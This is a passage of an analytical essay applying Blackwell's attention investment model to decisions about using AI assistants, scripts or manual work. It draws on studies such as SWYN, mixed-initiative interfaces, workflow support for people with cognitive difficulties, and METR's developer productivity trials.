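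Aghaee and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pretended to be interested because they thought the researchers wanted them to be. A larger limitation for judging Blackwell's model is that the researchers paid everyone to write a rule, so the results concern what people enjoy about programming once they are doing it. They don't show that enjoyment makes people choose to program, or that it matters more than the attention they expect to save.

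### What would count against the model

A better test would let participants choose their method. Researchers could give people a document with a repeated error and ask how much effort it would take to correct by hand or with search and replace, how likely each method was to go wrong and how much they would enjoy using it. The participants would then correct the document however they liked. It would count heavily against the model if people whose estimates clearly favoured search and replace were no more likely to use it than people whose estimates favoured working by hand. It would also count heavily against the model if enjoyment, or the method a person had used last time, predicted the choice and the other estimates did not improve the prediction. Choices by people whose estimates barely favoured one method would show little either way.

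The DVD experiment suggests another test, which would take longer. Researchers could let people program a recorder, tell half of those who overestimated the time how long they had taken, and count how many recordings everyone programmed over the following months. If Blackwell is right about why people avoid the timer, those who learned the true figure should use the timer more, provided they believed the figure and the task then seemed like less work. If their estimates came down but they still started recordings by hand, something other than the effort they expected was keeping them from the timer.

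## Choosing between an AI assistant, a program and doing the task by hand

In *Program Synthesis*, a lecture to master's students at Cambridge, Blackwell (2025) began with a remark by the founder of an AI trade association that the main problem companies face is time wasted on repetitive processes. He asked whether "agentic" AI, which carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, might be the solution. In the interaction he described, the user gives one example of the task and adds, "You do the rest." The system is to do the others the same way, so it has to determine which cases are "others" and what "the same way" means.

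Flash Fill, an Excel feature that Blackwell demonstrates in the lecture, shows that one example can fit several rules. The user types the desired result next to the first row of a list, presses a key combination, and Excel fills in the remaining rows. If the first row is "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace", the rule could be to take the second word or to take the last word. These rules give different results for "Mary Ann Evans", but that name may be two thousand rows down. The list may also contain a company name, which perhaps should be left out. A second example containing three names would show which rule the user meant, but the user would first have to think of such names.

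In programming by example, the user demonstrates a case and the system infers a general program from it. A demonstration leaves gaps, and so does a description in words. Someone who asks an assistant to remove duplicates from an address book may not have decided whether Jon Smith at work and Jonathan Smith at home are the same person. Automation always needs an abstraction, and Blackwell presents programming by example as a way of forming one while the user works only with individual cases. He considers it essential that the user and the system can then "discuss" the general rule. The system shows what it has inferred, the user points out a case that should be different, and the system tries again.

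Blackwell's own system SWYN, short for "See What You Need", infers a search pattern from pieces of text that the user selects. Programmers write such patterns in a compact notation that users find very hard to understand. One of his examples, for Cambridge telephone numbers, is (0|0044)1223[356][0-9]+. He puts it into words: find either "0" or "0044", followed by "1223", followed by a 3, 5 or 6, followed by one or more digits. A user who reads this can see that the pattern will miss a number that begins with +44 or has a 7 after the area code, and that it sets no limit on the number's length. These faults would be harder to find by looking through the results, because the numbers that the pattern missed would not be there.

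### When asking is cheap

An assistant that accepts ordinary English mainly reduces the investment, because the user no longer has to find the right feature and learn its notation. In a keynote, Lewis (2023) illustrated this change with programs that the language model GPT-4 had written from plain requests, such as a request for the code of a web page.

The break-even formula, (I + p·L) / ((1−p)·(c−v)), shows how much a smaller investment might matter. In this illustrative example, the assistant reduces the investment (I) from 40 units of attention to 5. Each manual correction (c) still takes 5 units, the risk of failure (p) is 0.2, and a failure (L) takes another 20 units. If checking each result (v) takes 1 unit, the break-even point is 9 divided by 3.2, or about 3 repetitions. Someone who uses search and replace every day breaks even at the same point, so the assistant here gives a newcomer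 the same advantage as long practice.

However, the newcomer may need to check more carefully, because they have to find out what changed in the document, whereas someone who typed the search term knows what it should have changed. If each check takes 4 units, the break-even point rises to about 11 repetitions. If it takes 5 or more, delegation is never worthwhile.

Checking an AI assistant's output can take as much effort as the assistant saves. A participant in a pilot study in PPIG's *Proceedings of the 34th Annual Workshop* (2023) came close to describing this. The study had two people use Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, to work with data. One of them noticed that the chatbot might have made up some of the figures in a table, and felt that having to search for each one by hand "severely limited the benefits". The experience of two people with a 2023 chatbot isn't enough to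 establish how common this is now.

In *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, Advait Sarkar asks what happens to Blackwell's model when automating a task takes little or no attention. He suggests that people may then decide mainly on other grounds, such as trust and agency (the feeling of being the one who acts), or may still weigh attention but spend it on kinds of programming that do not exist yet.

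If "automation costs nothing" means that I is zero, the break-even point is 1.25 repetitions when a check takes 1 unit and 5 repetitions when it takes 4, and delegation still never saves effort when it takes 5. The user therefore still has to weigh the effort of doing the task against the effort of checking the result. Trust is already part of this calculation because it affects how much people check. As Sarkar points out, someone who sees that a spreadsheet total uses the SUM function does not need to check the addition. Agency fits less well because, like enjoyment, it would need its own measure.

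People can also choose to check less. Sarkar cites research in which end users accepted errors that did not matter to them and corrected others by hand. If a check takes 4 units and the user checks one result in four, checking takes an average of 1 unit per result, but the user misses more errors. Even if that raises the loss from a failure from 20 to 100 units, the break-even point is about 8 repetitions instead of 11. With a payroll, where one missed error could cause a far greater loss, the user should probably check everything or do the work by hand.

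Showing the user the rule that the assistant has inferred can also save attention. Suppose the user spends 10 units of attention reading the rule, and this reduces the attention needed to check each result from 4 units to 1. The investment rises to 15, but the break-even point falls from about 11 repetitions to 6. This supports Blackwell's design in terms of his own model, provided that the user can understand the rule and that reading it does make the later checks easier.

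### Asking again or keeping a program

Litt (2023) asked when people will want a chatbot, a one-off script, or a custom interface that they use once and throw away. Until recently, cleaning up a list automatically usually required a script, even for a single use. Sarkar notes that generative AI can change the data directly, which makes many such scripts unnecessary. But the user then has to verify the result without seeing how the AI produced it, and may later want to replace the AI with a script that does the same thing every time.

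How often the task recurs makes a large difference. Suppose a club secretary has to correct 10 entries in a membership list every month, with the same manual cost, risk and cost of failure as before. Asking the assistant to change the entries takes 5 units each month. The secretary could instead write a program, which takes 40 units once, or ask the assistant for one, which takes 5 units once plus 10 to read it. Each result takes 1 unit to check unless the table gives a different figure. If a program fails, the secretary goes back to working by hand for the whole period.

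| Method | Expected cost, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Assistant changes the entries, 1 unit per check | 27 | 81 | 162 |
| Assistant changes the entries, 4 units per check | 51 | 153 | 306 |
| Secretary writes a program | 62 | 98 | 152 |
| Assistant writes a program, secretary reads it | 37 | 73 | 127 |

For a single month, letting the assistant change the entries takes the least attention if they are easy to check. If they are hard to check, it takes slightly more attention than working by hand, however many months the job continues, because the secretary has to write a new request and check new results each time. From the third month, the secretary uses the least attention by asking the assistant for a program and reading it.

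The program may stop working if something changes. An accountant told Sarkar and Gordon that a small change in the world can wipe out an investment. This risk matters less when the program takes little attention to replace. A second program from the assistant, at 15 units, would bring the six-month total to 142, still below the 162 for asking every month. If the list's layout changed every month, the secretary would do better to ask each time.

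### Controls instead of prompts

Writing a request can take more attention than these examples assume, particularly if the user has to try several wordings. Morris and Blackwell (2023), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models via Mixed Initiative Interaction*, removed the need for users to write a request. They built a form for entering email addresses, intended for older people and others with impairments that make exact typing difficult. The program inserted the user's text into a fixed prompt that Morris and Blackwell had tested in advance, and sent it to OpenAI's Codex model. The user saw only ordinary controls with suggested corrections, not the prompt.

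The form used mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the user or the system can propose the next step. Interruptions also take attention, so the program estimated how much help the user needed and made a suggestion only when the expected benefit was high enough and the user had paused. The suggestion disappeared if the user ignored it or kept typing. The user could also choose from four levels of support: a plain text box, grey text that completed the address, a drop-down menu of suggestions, and a screen that showed each wrong, missing or extra character.

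Fourteen Cambridge undergraduates tried the form while the program added errors to their typing to imitate the intended users. Morris and Blackwell report 62.5% fewer errors and a lower perceived workload. Participants did best when they could move freely between the levels. But they left more errors uncorrected with the most detailed screen than with the plain box, and found that screen the most frustrating, apparently because it showed too many pop-ups. Some students preferred to correct everything themselves because they found it quicker.

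The free choice of levels always came last, so practice may account for some of its advantage, and each participant entered only three addresses per condition. Morris and Blackwell present the design as better support for attention investment than prompting in a chat, but they compared their controls with a plain text box, not a chat. Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) did compare their tool with an ordinary chatbot. It let people edit text, code and images by pointing at the parts they wanted a language model to change. People worked 50% faster with the tool and wrote half as many prompts, which were 72% shorter. This is probably because they could point at a paragraph instead of describing which one they meant.

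Agents that work alone for longer have the same problem with interruptions. They often stop to ask for confirmation at a bad moment or when nothing is in doubt, and at other times they carry on with a wrong assumption. In the formula, each unnecessary question raises the checking cost, and each undetected wrong assumption adds to the risk. A designer can easily reduce one by increasing the other, so an agent that interrupts less does not necessarily save attention.

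### Automating a task for someone else

Claxton and Blackwell (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Collaborative Workflow Support for Online Tasks*, divide the work between two people. A "workflow encoder", perhaps a grandchild, describes the steps for using a website in a simple visual language. A "support seeker" with mild cognitive difficulties later follows those steps to complete a task such as applying for a parking permit. A browser extension can display written instructions, highlight the next button, or carry out the step itself.

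The extension uses pauses and mouse movements to estimate whether the support seeker is struggling and whether to offer more help. It separately calculates whether to report a possible fault in the instructions, weighing the effort the encoder would waste if nothing is wrong against the trouble an unreported fault would cause this support seeker and later ones. This is Blackwell's joint utility model, although the paper never mentions attention investment.

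The encoder (the grandchild) invests the attention, while the support seeker (the grandparent) gets much of the pay-off and bears most of the risk. Suppose writing the steps takes the grandchild 40 units of attention, and helping in person takes 20 units each time. The grandchild breaks even after two uses, without counting any benefit to the grandparent. But the grandparent may be unable to tell if the steps are wrong, and a calculation based only on the grandchild's attention would leave out that risk.

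Claxton and Blackwell tested the two roles separately, with six people in each. All six encoders, students who were not expert programmers, produced five working sets of instructions in under half an hour and reported a low workload. Most of the support seekers found the help useful, especially the highlighting, though one complained that the automatic scrolling had "gone ballistic". Some tasks were easy enough to finish without support. The studies suggest that the encoder's investment can be small. Claxton and Blackwell did not follow pairs over time, so the studies can't show whether the two people together save attention.

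### Forecasts and measured times

Even professional programmers, who have the most experience with AI assistants, can misjudge how much time an assistant saves. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. When they could use AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions.

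METR's trial is relevant to the estimates that Blackwell's model depends on, although METR did not design it to test the model. The results don't show how people choose a method, because METR assigned it. Unlike someone who misses a programme by trusting the video timer, these developers saw nothing go wrong and kept their mistaken estimate. Overconfidence may therefore last longer when lost time is the only sign of a poor investment.

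The assistant may also have saved them attention while making them slower. A developer who reads the news while an agent runs will take longer but may concentrate less. Waiting takes little attention if the person can do something else, and a lot if they have to keep the problem in mind or work out afterwards where they were. Researchers would have to measure mental effort as well as time to find out which applies.

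METR's later findings, from February 2026, were more favourable to AI. With newer tools, developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those developers were making the sort of choice Blackwell's model describes, which removed from the experiment some of the tasks on which AI might have helped most.

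### Better languages or more AI

Blackwell argues more broadly that people need better ways to tell computers what to do. *Moral Codes* (Blackwell, 2024) begins with a chapter called "Are You Paying Attention?", followed by one on AI that writes code, "Would You Like Me to Do the Rest?" According to the publisher, the book argues that "we need better programming languages", not more artificial intelligence. The title stands for More Open Representations, Accessible to Learning, with Control Over Digital Expression. According to Willard McCarty's 2023 announcement of the book, a computer is useful only if people can instruct it, understand what it is doing, and change it on their own terms.

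Attention investment supports part of this case. A language that is easier to learn reduces the investment, and one that is easier to read reduces the attention needed to check a program. In the book's conclusion, which Sarkar quotes, Blackwell writes that people with suitable notations can use simple automation "to make their lives less mechanical, rather than more". So he objects to automation that people can't inspect or direct, not to all automation.

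However, judging by the secretary's figures, better languages and more AI can work together. The method that took the least attention over several months was a program that the assistant wrote and the secretary could read. The secretary would have had to invest 40 units without the assistant, and the checks might have taken more attention than the work without a readable program. Blackwell says in the 2025 lecture that tools such as Claude Code and Copilot are advancing rapidly, and that people are still learning which notations they can be combined with.

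Sarkar doubts that code will remain the best means of control for non-programmers. They already find code hard to read, so it may not help them much when an assistant fails at something complicated. He thinks designers could offer other kinds of control, such as letting people break a request into smaller steps, and could explain a program without showing its code. SWYN's description of a telephone pattern in words is an early example. A language model's explanation, however, may not match what the program does. SWYN derives its description directly from the pattern, so users can check the pattern by reading the description.

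Sarkar also expects people to attempt harder tasks as assistants improve, just as wider roads attract more traffic. If so, people may use the attention they save on simple jobs to specify and check more ambitious ones. He leaves open whether future assistants will make that checking easy, and in his essay he assumes the spread of generative AI without testing it.

If assistants became so reliable that nobody needed to check their work, saving attention would give most people little reason to learn a notation. Blackwell's case would then rest on his other argument, that abstractions people can use and control are fundamental to human freedom and creativity. People who could only ask for results would still depend on what the assistant's supplier was able and willing to provide.
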